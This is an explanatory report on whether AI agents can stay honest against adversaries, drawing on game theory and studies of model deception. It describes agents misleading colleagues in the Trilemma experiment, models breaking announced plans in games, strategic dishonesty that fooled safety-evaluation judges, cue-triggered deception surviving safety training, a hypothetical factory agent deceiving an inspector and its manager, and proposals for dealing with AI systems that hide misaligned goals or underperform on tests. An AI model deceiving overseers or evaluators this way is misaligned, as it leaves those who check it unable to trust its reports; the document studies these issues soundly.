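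The researchers also tried two ways to make an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers while the model runs. The second method trains the model to prefer honest answers even when its inputs are disturbed. Steering at its strongest setting reduced deception from 86% of runs to zero, and the training reduced it to 6%.

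Some of the same researchers had helped develop both methods, using scenarios in which a model reports on itself rather than games like this one. The methods' success here suggests that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to another. A developer who wanted a generally honest model to bluff opponents might therefore have to work against its honesty training. The honest agent got a food room to itself less often, in 27% of runs under the strongest steering and 37% after honesty training, compared with 80% before, partly because faster opponents believed its warnings and took the rooms first.

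Steering can also undo some of the harm from narrow training, though it can restore honesty more fully than other good behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. This lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two versions of steering raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

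### Grading the risk

How much care a developer should take depends partly on what the model could do outside the game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive systems, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Assessors would score a project on which ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. The highest score decides the level, so a project that scored 1 on four of these and 3 on the fifth would be at level 3.

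| Level | Typical research | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tutorial that deceives people and reveals it at once | Ordinary documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded or consented setting | Isolated code, access controls, publication guidelines |
| 3 | Methods that could cause serious or lasting harm | Detection and countermeasures built alongside, institutional oversight, monitoring |
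| 4 | Methods designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm | Notice to regulators, outside security audits, limits on publication |

A program that only played poker would probably belong at level 2. A general model trained to invent price quotes from rival suppliers would probably belong at level 3 or above, because a company could send copies to thousands of suppliers. The levels don't depend on what the researchers intend, which is helpful here because the broader damage in the emergent misalignment experiments can occur without anyone intending it.

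Still, assessors can only score harms they foresee. If they wrongly assumed that a bargaining model would lie only when bargaining, they would underestimate the harm it could do, and no experiment seems to have tested that assumption yet. The habit may also be hard to remove. The proposal cites work in which researchers trained models to deceive after a particular cue, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

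### Mistaking an inspector for an attacker

A model would need to know whom it may deceive even if its deception never spread. Suppose a factory's agent answers outside messages and guards the network, and its rules let it lie to attackers. An unfamiliar agent connects without notice, lists the machines on the network, and asks for the fault records of a metal press. An intruder planning sabotage might do the same, so the factory's agent sends false records showing that the press's safety guard has never failed.

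The visitor belongs to a government safety inspector who makes unannounced checks. The guard has failed twice that month, but the inspector closes the file and the press keeps running. The agent then tells the factory's manager that it misled an intruder, so the manager is misinformed too.

If the agent had refused, the inspector would have known something was missing and could have telephoned the factory. Suppose lying to an attacker is worth $10,000 more than refusing, because it wastes the attacker's time. Suppose also that lying to an inspector costs $1 million more than refusing, because somebody may get hurt. Even if nine out of ten such visitors are attackers, lying gains $9,000 on average (0.9 × $10,000) and costs $100,000 (0.1 × $1,000,000). Lying is better than refusing only if the agent is more than 99% sure the visitor is an attacker.

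Somebody could also cause the mistake on purpose. A manager who wanted to hide the faults might tell the agent that criminals had been impersonating inspectors. An outsider could send attacks that seemed to come from the inspector's address, so that the agent would lie when the real inspector called.

The agent's own goals might also bias its judgement. An agent rewarded for keeping the press running has a reason to see the inspector as a threat, because the inspector can stop production. If an adversary is anyone whose aims conflict with the agent's, the agent would be correct to count the inspector as one. The manufacturer's auditor, or a developer who wants to retrain the agent, might be one too. A rule that let agents deceive adversaries in this broad sense would let them deceive many of the people who check their work.

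A model that lies to malicious users can also mislead its developers, because safety testers often pose as such users to see whether the model will help them. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* tested automated judges on fake answers that models gave to harmful requests, and every judge mistook the fakes for harmful answers. The lies would mislead a criminal, but they also gave the people responsible for the models a false measure of how dangerous the models were.

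Models also make the opposite mistake. The same researchers trained a model to answer math problems with harmful themes incorrectly and ordinary ones correctly. It often mistook the harmful problems for ordinary ones and answered them correctly. An agent that relied on lies to stop attackers would sometimes help them instead.

The factory could avoid most of this by having its agent withhold the records until it had used the inspector's published contact details to confirm who was asking. The factory could also keep a decoy server for intruders, as long as the decoy held no safety records and the agent answered direct questions honestly or not at all. An exemption for poker doesn't require judging anyone's motives, because everyone at the table has agreed to play.

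## Can an agent commit to honesty when its opponent does not?

The factory's agent could have refused to send its fault records instead of faking them. An agent can refuse without the other side's cooperation, so it can commit to honesty even if its opponent keeps lying.

The agent can still keep secrets, refuse offers, bargain hard and attack without warning, as it can under the truthfulness standards. It can also make threats it intends to carry out. "If the price is still above $85 on Friday, we will redesign the product to use another part" is honest if the manufacturer has decided to redesign the product in that case.

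An agent that bids honestly against a counterpart that shades its bids still earns less, as in the sealed-bid game. It may also be unable to keep a secret by staying silent.

### How silence comes to mean weakness

Suppose a defender's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and an attacker offers better terms the stronger it thinks the defender is. The defender knows its strength and can state it or stay silent. It can't lie, and the attacker knows this.

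If every defender stayed silent, the attacker would estimate the average strength, 5.5. Defenders of strength 6 or more would then gain by speaking. That leaves only strengths 1 to 5 among the silent, so the attacker's estimate of a silent defender falls to 3. Defenders of strength 4 and 5 now gain by speaking, which lowers the estimate to 2. Those of strength 3 speak next, the estimate falls to 1.5, and those of strength 2 speak as well, so the attacker can infer that any defender who is still silent has a strength of 1.

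Economists call this unravelling, and two papers explain why it happens. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who can't lie and a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something.

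These models need something to stop sellers from lying. Grossman's diamond seller gives a warranty, so a buyer can return a diamond that weighs less than promised. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the result as depending on fraud law strong enough to prevent sellers from lying. An AI agent's commitment to honesty could serve the same purpose if its opponents believed it.

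The commitment therefore makes silence riskier for an honest agent than for a known liar. An attacker would believe an honest agent's claim to be strong, so it learns more when that agent stays silent than when a liar does. The earlier result, in which a buyer that kept quiet about its limit did as well as a liar nobody believed, assumed that the seller drew no conclusion from the silence.

Whether buyers end up revealing their price limits depends on what the seller does with the information. If the seller charges exactly the limit it learns, no buyer gains by revealing one. But suppose the seller has a limit of $70, splits the difference between the two limits, and assumes a silent buyer's limit is $85. A buyer with a limit of $80 would then pay $77.50 by staying silent and $75 by revealing its limit. Buyers with low limits would reveal them, and the seller would start to assume that silent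 buyers could pay more, which would give more buyers a reason to reveal theirs.

Real listeners may be less sceptical than this theory requires, as the less informed grocery bargainers were. Silence may therefore protect an agent better today than it would against a careful opponent.

### Keeping a secret without lying

A principal can stop the unravelling by telling its agent never to discuss its strength, whatever that strength is. If defenders with a strength of 10 also stay silent, the attacker's estimate stays at 5.5. Averaged over all ten strengths, the defender does no worse than under full disclosure, which also produces an average estimate of 5.5. But a defender with a strength of 10 could raise the attacker's estimate by 4.5 by breaking the policy, so the policy works only if the attacker believes that it wouldn't. If an honest agent says "I never discuss our strength", the attacker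 has a reason to believe it, whereas a liar could say the same thing when its side was weak and still reveal its strength when it was strong.

An attacker can treat the policy as a sign of weakness if the principal adopted it after learning of its own weakness. A developer could avoid this by building the refusal into the agent it sells to every customer, so that strong and weak customers have the same policy. The agent would also always have to refuse narrower questions, such as whether its strength is above 3.

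Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the defender. In 1904, Japan couldn't explain how it meant to beat Russia without spoiling the plan. Suppose that proving its strength lowers a defender's payoff by 2 points because the evidence shows the attacker where its guns are. Defenders with strengths of 8, 9 and 10 would still disclose, since even 8 − 2 = 6 is better than the 5.5 they would get by staying silent. The attacker's estimate for silent defenders would then fall to 4, so a defender with a strength of 7 would disclose, and then to 3.5, so one with a strength of 6 would too. With only strengths 1 to 5 silent, the estimate is 3, and a defender with a strength of 5 would get 5 − 2 = 3 by disclosing, no more than by staying silent. The five weakest types therefore stay silent, and the attacker can't tell them apart.

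Silence also reveals less when the agent might not know the answer. Suppose the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the agent doesn't know its own side's strength. Of 20 equally likely cases, 10 have an ignorant agent, whose side has an average strength of 5.5, and 10 have an informed one. If informed agents speak only when their strength is 5 or more, the silent cases are the 10 ignorant ones and 4 informed ones, with an average strength of 2.5. The attacker's estimate is then (10 × 5.5 + 4 × 2.5) / 14, or about 4.6, so an informed agent with a strength of 4 does better by staying silent. A principal can create this doubt honestly by not telling its agent things it doesn't need to know. For example, a manufacturer could give its purchasing agent a target price but not the real limit.

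### What current agents do when pressed for a reason

Current agents often choose a misleading reason over an honest refusal. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which four employees' personal agents decide over Slack who will do which of two tasks. Alice and Carol have each told their agents in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of them must join him, and both are much better prepared for his task than for the other. Their agents have instructions not to reveal the confidence, but another agent keeps asking for the "actual obstacle". Alice's agent can mislead the others, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give way and let Alice work with Bob.

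Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues, though nobody had told them to. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 offered a true consideration as if it were their real reason. The other 28 who tried to avoid Bob deceived no one, and most of them declined to explain. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. The rest usually failed because neither side gave way.

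Agents kept secrets better when told more firmly to do so. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a strict one. But the share that avoided deception fell from 38% with no instruction to about 20% with either instruction. If a principal orders secrecy without deciding how its agent should answer questions, the agent may lie.

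Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strict instruction did not reduce false claims. Of 100 agents, 30 made false claims with the addition and 28 without it. The number that made them without noting in their reasoning that the claim was false rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues consider this a small effect, but suggest that the addition led agents to leave out their doubts instead of acting on them. In the main experiment, 20 agents noted that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then reasoned the doubt away.

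The agents were also poor at judging what a message would reveal. Before posting, they tended to check whether it named Bob or an incident, but not what a reader could work out from it. A typical message, usually posted in a channel that Bob could read, said that "the pairing" on one task was a hard constraint. An agent that is careless about what its messages reveal will also give away secrets through its refusals.

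Models differed, and the same model could behave differently in similar situations. Every agent running on Kimi K3 misled its colleagues, whereas 11 of 20 running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement. In another test, a colleague offered Alice's agent a 4pm meeting that the agent could easily have moved, and Bob then proposed a meeting for the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the first meeting as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs, and Kimi K3 rarely did. The second test used the strict confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the difference between the tests.

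All these results come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed to make refusing awkward. The agents were dealing with coworkers and protecting someone from harassment, so the rates may differ for agents trying to get a better price from a rival.

### When a reputation for honesty pays

An agent that gives up a profitable lie may recover the lost profit later if people trust it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are unclear. That person earns trust by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but may eventually gain more by using that trust to deceive.

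Suppose the purchasing agent can save $5 by lying, and the supplier finds out afterwards. The supplier skips some checks as long as it trusts the agent, which saves the manufacturer $2 on each later deal. If the chance of another deal after each one is d, the manufacturer can expect d / (1 − d) more deals. Honesty is more profitable if 2d / (1 − d) is greater than 5, which means d must be above 5/7, or about 71%. If a lie on a much larger contract would save $50, d would have to be above 25/26, or about 96%. A reputation built on small deals is therefore a weak guarantee when the stakes suddenly rise or the relationship is about to end.

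A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for always behaving the same way. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that serves a series of customers, each of whom buys once and can see whether the firm has kept its word in the past. The firm gains 1 from selling high quality to a trusting customer when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. If costs are low 80% of the time, a firm that always supplies high quality averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A firm that truthfully announces what it will supply can supply high quality only when costs are low and earn nothing the rest of the time, so it averages 0.8.

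But honesty doesn't guarantee that customers will believe the firm. In one equilibrium, they suspect that any firm promising high quality is a cheat. An honest firm then has no reason to promise high quality, so customers never see such a promise kept, and the firm earns nothing.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do solves this. Suppose that each time there is a small chance the firm can supply only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is visiting, and a small chance it can supply only low quality. An honest firm will then sometimes announce each level, so customers can't conclude from a promise of high quality that the firm is a cheat. When customers doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, later customers trust the firm more. This can happen only a limited number of times, so a patient firm earns close to 0.8 in every equilibrium.

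Enemies could fall into the same trap if each treated every peace offer as a trick. An honest agent would stop making offers, and the enemy would never learn that its offers were sincere. If a government had to propose talks every month, the enemy could no longer treat a proposal as a sign of bad faith, though it would still have to see some of the proposals honoured.

Promising too early can also damage a reputation. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note in the published version that a player who makes announcements before knowing what will be possible may lose credibility even if it keeps every promise it can. An agent that offers a ceasefire before checking that its principal will approve it takes the same risk.

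Copies of one model can build a reputation faster than a person can. Many opponents will deal with a company's agent only once, but if all copies behave alike, any copy's record is evidence about the others. Suppose other people discover one lie in 100, and each discovery costs the model's users $2 on each of the next N deals they make between them. A lie then costs them 0.01 × $2 × N = $0.02N on average, which is more than the $5 it saves once N is above 250. The users of a popular model will together make more than 250 purchases, even though one manufacturer may never make that many.

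This shared reputation is reliable only to the extent that the copies behave consistently. A principal can give its copy different instructions or train it further, and GPT-5.6 Sol was much more honest in one office scenario than in another. An opponent should give most weight to how the model has behaved in similar dealings.

### Threats from an honest agent

An opponent that believes an agent's offers will also believe its threats. Suppose criminals threaten to publish a hospital's records, which would cost the hospital $1 million, and the hospital thinks such groups carry out one threat in five. If the hospital considers only the money and expects payment to prevent publication, it should pay at most $200,000. If the criminals negotiate through an agent that has never made an empty threat, the hospital should pay up to $1 million.

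Economists have studied the same effect in people. In a model of lobbying and extortion that Ernesto Dal Bó helped develop, a player who stays around for a long time builds a reputation for carrying out threats, and profits from it more easily if it can also offer payments.

An honesty rule also helps defenders, since an attacker is more likely to heed a warning from an agent that doesn't bluff. Because the rule strengthens both deterrence and extortion, a developer needs a separate rule about what its agent may threaten. Otherwise, a principal that wanted leverage might commit its agent to doing something harmful just to make a threat true.

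### Being honest with an AI that may be hostile

Two proposals describe limited forms of one-sided honesty in a different kind of conflict, between an AI company and an AI system that may have opposing goals. The researcher Lukas Finnveden made the first in *Being honest with AIs*, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An AI system with hostile goals might accept a deal, such as revealing those goals in exchange for computing time. But it has little reason to believe an offer, because its developers control what it sees and remembers and often test it with invented situations.

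Finnveden proposes that companies never lie to an AI system about deals that would benefit both sides, such as paying it to reveal how far its goals differ from theirs, to do safety research, or to stop deliberately underperforming on tests. The same rule would apply when they tell it that a copy of itself has accepted a deal, or ask whether it consents to its work. Companies would not stage fake versions of these situations as experiments, but they could still stage offers from criminals or foreign adversaries.

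Under this policy, companies could still deceive a model in other ways, such as training it on false information about building weapons, misleading it about safety measures, and inventing opportunities to seize power to see whether it took them. Finnveden argues that they could get most of the benefit without strictly deceiving the model, by telling it that some of what it had seen on these subjects was false but not which parts. The hospital that announced its three decoys without identifying them used the same method.

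Companies would have to avoid staging scenarios too similar to a real deal, but Finnveden admits that this boundary is vague. In his view, one past experiment on models with hidden bad behaviour broke the rule, because the researchers didn't follow through when the model confessed. He thinks the researcher Ryan Greenblatt set a better precedent when he offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the prompt contained false statements about Anthropic's training.

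Finnveden also suggests marking honest messages with a particular string of characters. A company would never lie to a model in a conversation that contained the string, and would filter the string out of anything outside users typed. Employees would then not have to judge whether a situation resembled a deal.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into a sample policy in which a pair of tags encloses each honest statement. It allows false statements between the tags only in the text a model first learns from, which may include online discussions of the tags, and in tests of models that must withstand any input and have been trained not to rely on the tags. Only designated administrators could use the tags, the company would log each use, and a compliance officer would publish a report every quarter. The company also could not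 make false offers of cooperation, even without the tags, to a model that didn't know about the policy, except in the tests described above.

A marker for trustworthy statements could cause a new kind of unravelling, in which a model distrusts everything outside the tags. The draft tries to prevent this by reserving the tags for rare cases and stating that their absence is not normally evidence of deception. That statement is somewhat credible because each use requires approval and a log entry, so many true messages won't have tags. Without those requirements, a model would have reason to be suspicious of an untagged offer.

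Both proposals would also compensate AI systems that harm their own interests by helping people, especially systems that someone deceived. Forethought's draft leaves the terms open, but the company would save its deployed models and the records of deceptive tests so that it could compensate the models later. Redwood Research's post acknowledges that if an AI system gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could give it anything close to 80% of the world's future resources in return.

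### What carries over to other opponents

These proposals concern people's honesty toward AI systems, so they don't directly answer how an AI agent should treat a rival. But the idea of promising honesty only in marked statements carries over easily. A manufacturer could announce that its purchasing agent may bluff about its price limit, but that anything it labels an authorised statement is true. The agent then wouldn't have to decide whether the supplier was an adversary, a decision the factory's agent got wrong.

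Finnveden warns that a company has to choose, for each model, between testing it with every possible lie and being able to make it believable offers. A government faces a similar choice with a channel for truce talks, since it can't use the channel for tricks and still expect the enemy to trust it.

An AI company can filter out forged tags because it controls what reaches its model, but nobody does this for messages between two rival firms. The supplier would need another way to check that an authorised statement came from the manufacturer.

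An AI company can also protect itself while being honest. Finnveden would pay an AI system for help with safety work only if the system could break its side of the deal without raising the risk much. Rivals can take similar precautions. For example, an army can sincerely offer a truce and keep its defences manned until the enemy stops firing.

Firms could offer compensation through a warranty like the diamond seller's. Suppose the manufacturer promises to pay the supplier $20 if an authorised statement turns out to be false. A lie that saves the manufacturer $5 then loses money on average if the supplier has more than a one in four chance of proving the statement false. Enemies at war can't easily collect such payments, so they would have to rely on reputation or make each side's honesty conditional on the other's.

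## Can honesty be made reciprocal?

Two adversaries can agree that each will be honest only as long as the other is. If one lies and the other finds out, both go back to lying permanently. The agreement works only if each side values future honest dealings more than one successful lie today.

### How much the future has to matter

We can calculate both for the sealed-bid game. Suppose the same buyer and seller play it repeatedly, with a new value and a new cost each round. They have agreed to bid their true limits, so a shaded bid is now a lie. After each round, each side learns whether the other lied.

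Each side averages 1/12 a round if both are honest and 9/128 if both shade. An agent that shades while the other side is honest gets 1/9. The liar therefore gains 1/9 − 1/12 = 1/36 (0.028) in that round and loses 1/12 − 9/128 = 5/384 (0.013) in every later round.

Let w be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. A weight of 0.9 could mean a 90% chance of another round, or that the agent values gains in the next round 10% less than gains now. The later rounds have a total weight of w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w / (1 − w). Honesty is worthwhile if 5/384 × w / (1 − w) is at least 1/36. So w / (1 − w) has to be at least 2.13, and w at least 32/47, or about 0.68.

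This threshold applies to an agent that chooses its reporting policy before it learns its value, and so weighs the average gain from lying. A buyer that already knows its value v gains v²/3 − v²/4 = v²/12 by lying in the current round. If v is 1, the gain is 1/12, three times the average, while the later losses are the same. The buyer then stays honest only if w / (1 − w) is at least 6.4, so w must be at least 0.86. For a buyer with a value of 0.5, w needs to be only 0.62. An agent that decides deal by deal will therefore be most tempted to lie on the most valuable deals, and a developer can reduce the temptation by fixing one policy for all deals.

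Lies are also hard to detect, since a seller that receives a bid of 0.5 can't tell an honest buyer with a value of 0.5 from a lying one with a value of 0.75. If only half of lies are detected, a liar loses half as much per lie on average, so w / (1 − w) has to be at least 4.27.

| Agent | Share of lies caught | Gain from one lie | Lowest w for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its policy before learning its value | All | 1/36 | 0.68 |
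| Already knows its value is 1 | All | 1/12 | 0.86 |
| Sets its policy before learning its value | Half | 1/36 | 0.81 |

An agent usually doesn't know how much its opponent cares about the future. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) studies this kind of agreement between players who each know only how much they themselves care about the future. Whether they can cooperate depends on how patient they are and what each believes about the other. The conditions become much more complicated with more than two players.

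### False accusations

An honest buyer with several low values in a row will look like a liar. Suppose that in each round there is a chance f that one side wrongly concludes the other has lied, and that this ends honesty for good. This has the same effect as lowering w to w × (1 − f), which now has to be at least 0.68. With a 5% chance of a false accusation, w has to be at least 0.72, and with a 20% chance, at least 0.85. Above 32%, no agent will stay honest, however patient it is.

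Even where the agreement holds at first, false accusations eventually break it. If each round has a 5% chance of one, the first comes after 20 rounds on average, and from then on both sides shade their bids even though neither has lied.

A shorter punishment does less damage. Both sides could shade for a fixed number of rounds after a lie and then return to honesty. An agent with a w of 0.9 would lose (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) × 5/384 = 0.032 over three rounds of shading, which is more than the 0.028 it gained by lying. If one honest round in 20 leads to a false accusation, honesty is worth a little less, so deterring a lie takes four rounds. The two sides would then be honest in about 20 rounds out of every 24. Deterring a buyer that already knew its value was 1 would take 12 rounds, even without false accusations.

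Some models may not forgive at all, in which case one mistake would end cooperation for good. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after a single bad round.

An accusation can also be a lie. A buyer with an unusually high value might claim that the seller cheated last time as an excuse to understate that value now. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies a theorem by the economists Kandori and Matsushima to cases in which each side has only its own uncertain evidence of cheating. Each player reports its evidence truthfully if the report doesn't affect its own earnings. The $20 warranty in the earlier example breaks this condition, because the supplier collects the money when it shows that a statement was false. If the supplier had only suspicions, it would be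 better for the manufacturer to pay the $20 to someone else.

### Do language models keep their word to each other?

Shi and colleagues tested whether agents that meet repeatedly do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents planned privately, made an announcement and acted, as described earlier. Each agent then saw what everyone had done, rated how much it trusted each of them, and received those ratings before the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

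No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another. Claude broke none in a game that rewards everyone according to the least effort anyone makes, but 62% in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group.

Most broken announcements were planned. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the agents that broke their word had already written in their plans that they would say one thing and do another. But in four of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements, fewer than half were planned. For GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, 4.5% were.

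The models wrote the plans on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that the plans may not reflect how the models decided. The prompt also asked each agent two separate questions, what it planned to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ.

The clearest test of reciprocity was a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and is worth $10. Each diner gains $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each.

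When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. But they still hadn't learned to cooperate, and they earned $2 each in every round.

In another game, where players contribute tokens to a common pool that benefits everyone, honesty and cooperation grew together among Claude agents but not among GPT-5.2 agents. The Claude groups broke all their announcements in the first round and 8% in the last, and their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. The GPT-5.2 groups became just as honest, but their earnings stayed close to 5, which is what players get if nobody contributes.

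Llama was usually the victim in the restaurant game. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged $0.82 a round, while they averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. It did worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement. Llama saw the broken promises after each round, but the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

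Retaliation would not have helped Llama much. If it had switched to the expensive dish, the bill would have risen by $6, or $1.20 for each of the others, while each of them gained $3.80 by ordering that dish instead of the cheap one. A lone victim in a group of five can't take away enough to deter the rest, whereas in two-sided bargaining the victim can take away all the gains from honesty. The result also depended on the mix of agents. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 a round more than the others.

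### Agents that read each other's code

Players can retaliate only if there is a later round, but Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that two programs can cooperate in a single encounter if each can read the other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

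Contracts already work in a similar way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party promises to honour the terms only if the other does too.

A bargaining version could bid its true limit against an identical program and refuse to trade with any other. A principal that submitted a different program would get nothing instead of an average of 1/12. A milder penalty, such as shading bids against other programs, would not be enough. A buyer that already knew its value was 1 would expect 9/32 (0.281) if both sides shaded and 1/4 if both were honest, so it would submit a different program. A human seller might threaten not to trade and then relent, but a program that the seller can no longer change will carry out the threat.

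Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, such programs can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Many of these outcomes are bad. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, two programs that ignore each other's code and always play an ordinary equilibrium are still in equilibrium. Two agents that always shade their bids could therefore read each other's code perfectly and have no reason to change.

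Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same logic would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Each would therefore punish the other even though neither had lied.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that looks at behaviour instead. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates whatever the opponent does. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If the opponent is a similar program, the simulation contains another simulation, and so on, until one of them cooperates unconditionally and the rest follow. An opponent that always defects exploits it only 5% of the time. The method reaches fewer outcomes than exact matching, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program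 Equilibria* (2024) shows that programs relying on simulation can't achieve Tennenholtz's full range unless they share a source of random numbers.

Language models can write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could see each other's code, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model to judge what an opponent's code is meant to do, which avoids the need for a formal proof. But the judge could be wrong, and an opponent would have a reason to write code that looked more cooperative than it was.

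Even identical code doesn't show whether a principal has misinformed its agent, for example by giving it a false limit to report.

### Disclosing secrets on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to agents with private information. Each player chooses a device, such as a program, that determines how the player acts and which other players see its private information. Both can depend on the devices the others choose. The model assumes that players can prove what they reveal, so they can withhold information but can't fake it.

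Their example is a country that wants to prove its strength but can't without exposing a weak point. In the earlier offer game with strong and weak types equally likely, B offered 0.3 and a strong A fought. Now B can send inspectors, but they would also discover where A keeps its ammunition. B could then make a sneak attack that would raise its own payoff by 0.05 and lower A's by 0.15. Without inspectors, B wouldn't risk the attack, because guessing the wrong place would lower its payoff by more than 0.05.

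If a strong A let the inspectors in, it would get an offer of 0.7 and then lose 0.15 to the attack, leaving it with 0.55. Fighting is worth 0.7, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war happens.

With conditional disclosure, A's device admits the inspectors only if B's device commits B to leave the ammunition alone and to offer A 0.75 if it is strong and 0.35 if it is weak. A gains 0.05 whether it is strong or weak. B's average rises from 0.40 to 0.45, since it keeps 0.25 half the time and 0.65 the other half.

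In general, the players reveal everything to those who use the agreed device and carry out the agreed actions. If one player uses a different device, the others still share their secrets with each other but not with that player, and they punish it as harshly as they can. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player, whatever its secret, expects at least what it would get under that punishment.

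Some of these outcomes are fully efficient. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule them out, since nobody here can misreport a limit. In the sealed-bid game, each side could therefore earn the full 1/12 in a single meeting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that does this without exact matching, by adapting Oesterheld's method. It runs the other programs to see whether they would disclose their secrets and play their part, and does the same if they would. To keep the simulations from running forever, it occasionally discloses without checking. If it does so 1% of the time, an opponent that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The program also occasionally punishes another program that would have cooperated. The design hides from the programs how deep in the simulation they are, because a program able to detect that it was being simulated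 could cooperate there and cheat in reality.

In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no human institution or AI system had the abilities the theorem requires. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that runs it, which requires some form of inspection. Showing the code might also give away the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies examine each other and report only what each side's device has agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Agents from different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it, and rival armies have little reason to plan together.

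### Encounters that happen once

If both sides know which round is the last, neither loses anything later by lying in it. The threat to end honesty then doesn't deter lying in the round before, and the same reasoning undoes the agreement back to the first round. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) shows that two players who each hold information the other wants can keep exchanging it truthfully in a process with no fixed end. A purchasing agent and its regular supplier may be in that position, but a hospital and the criminals who have locked its files are not, since they probably expect to deal with each other only once.

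A public record of past behavior could make reciprocity possible between agents that never meet again. *CoopEval* (2026) tests this in social dilemmas by giving each language model new partners every round and showing it those partners' past interactions. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that models' cooperation, built up through repeated play, deteriorates when their partners keep changing.

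### A stronger opponent

The threat to end honesty is weak against a side that doesn't need the other. Suppose a large buyer has other suppliers, so it would average 0.080 a round instead of 0.070 if this agreement collapsed. A lie still gains it 0.028 but now lowers its payoff by only 0.0033 in each later round, so it stays honest only if its w is at least 0.89. If its alternatives are worth 1/12 or more, the threat gives it no reason to be honest. The small supplier has no other buyer, so it must stay honest or lose its customer.

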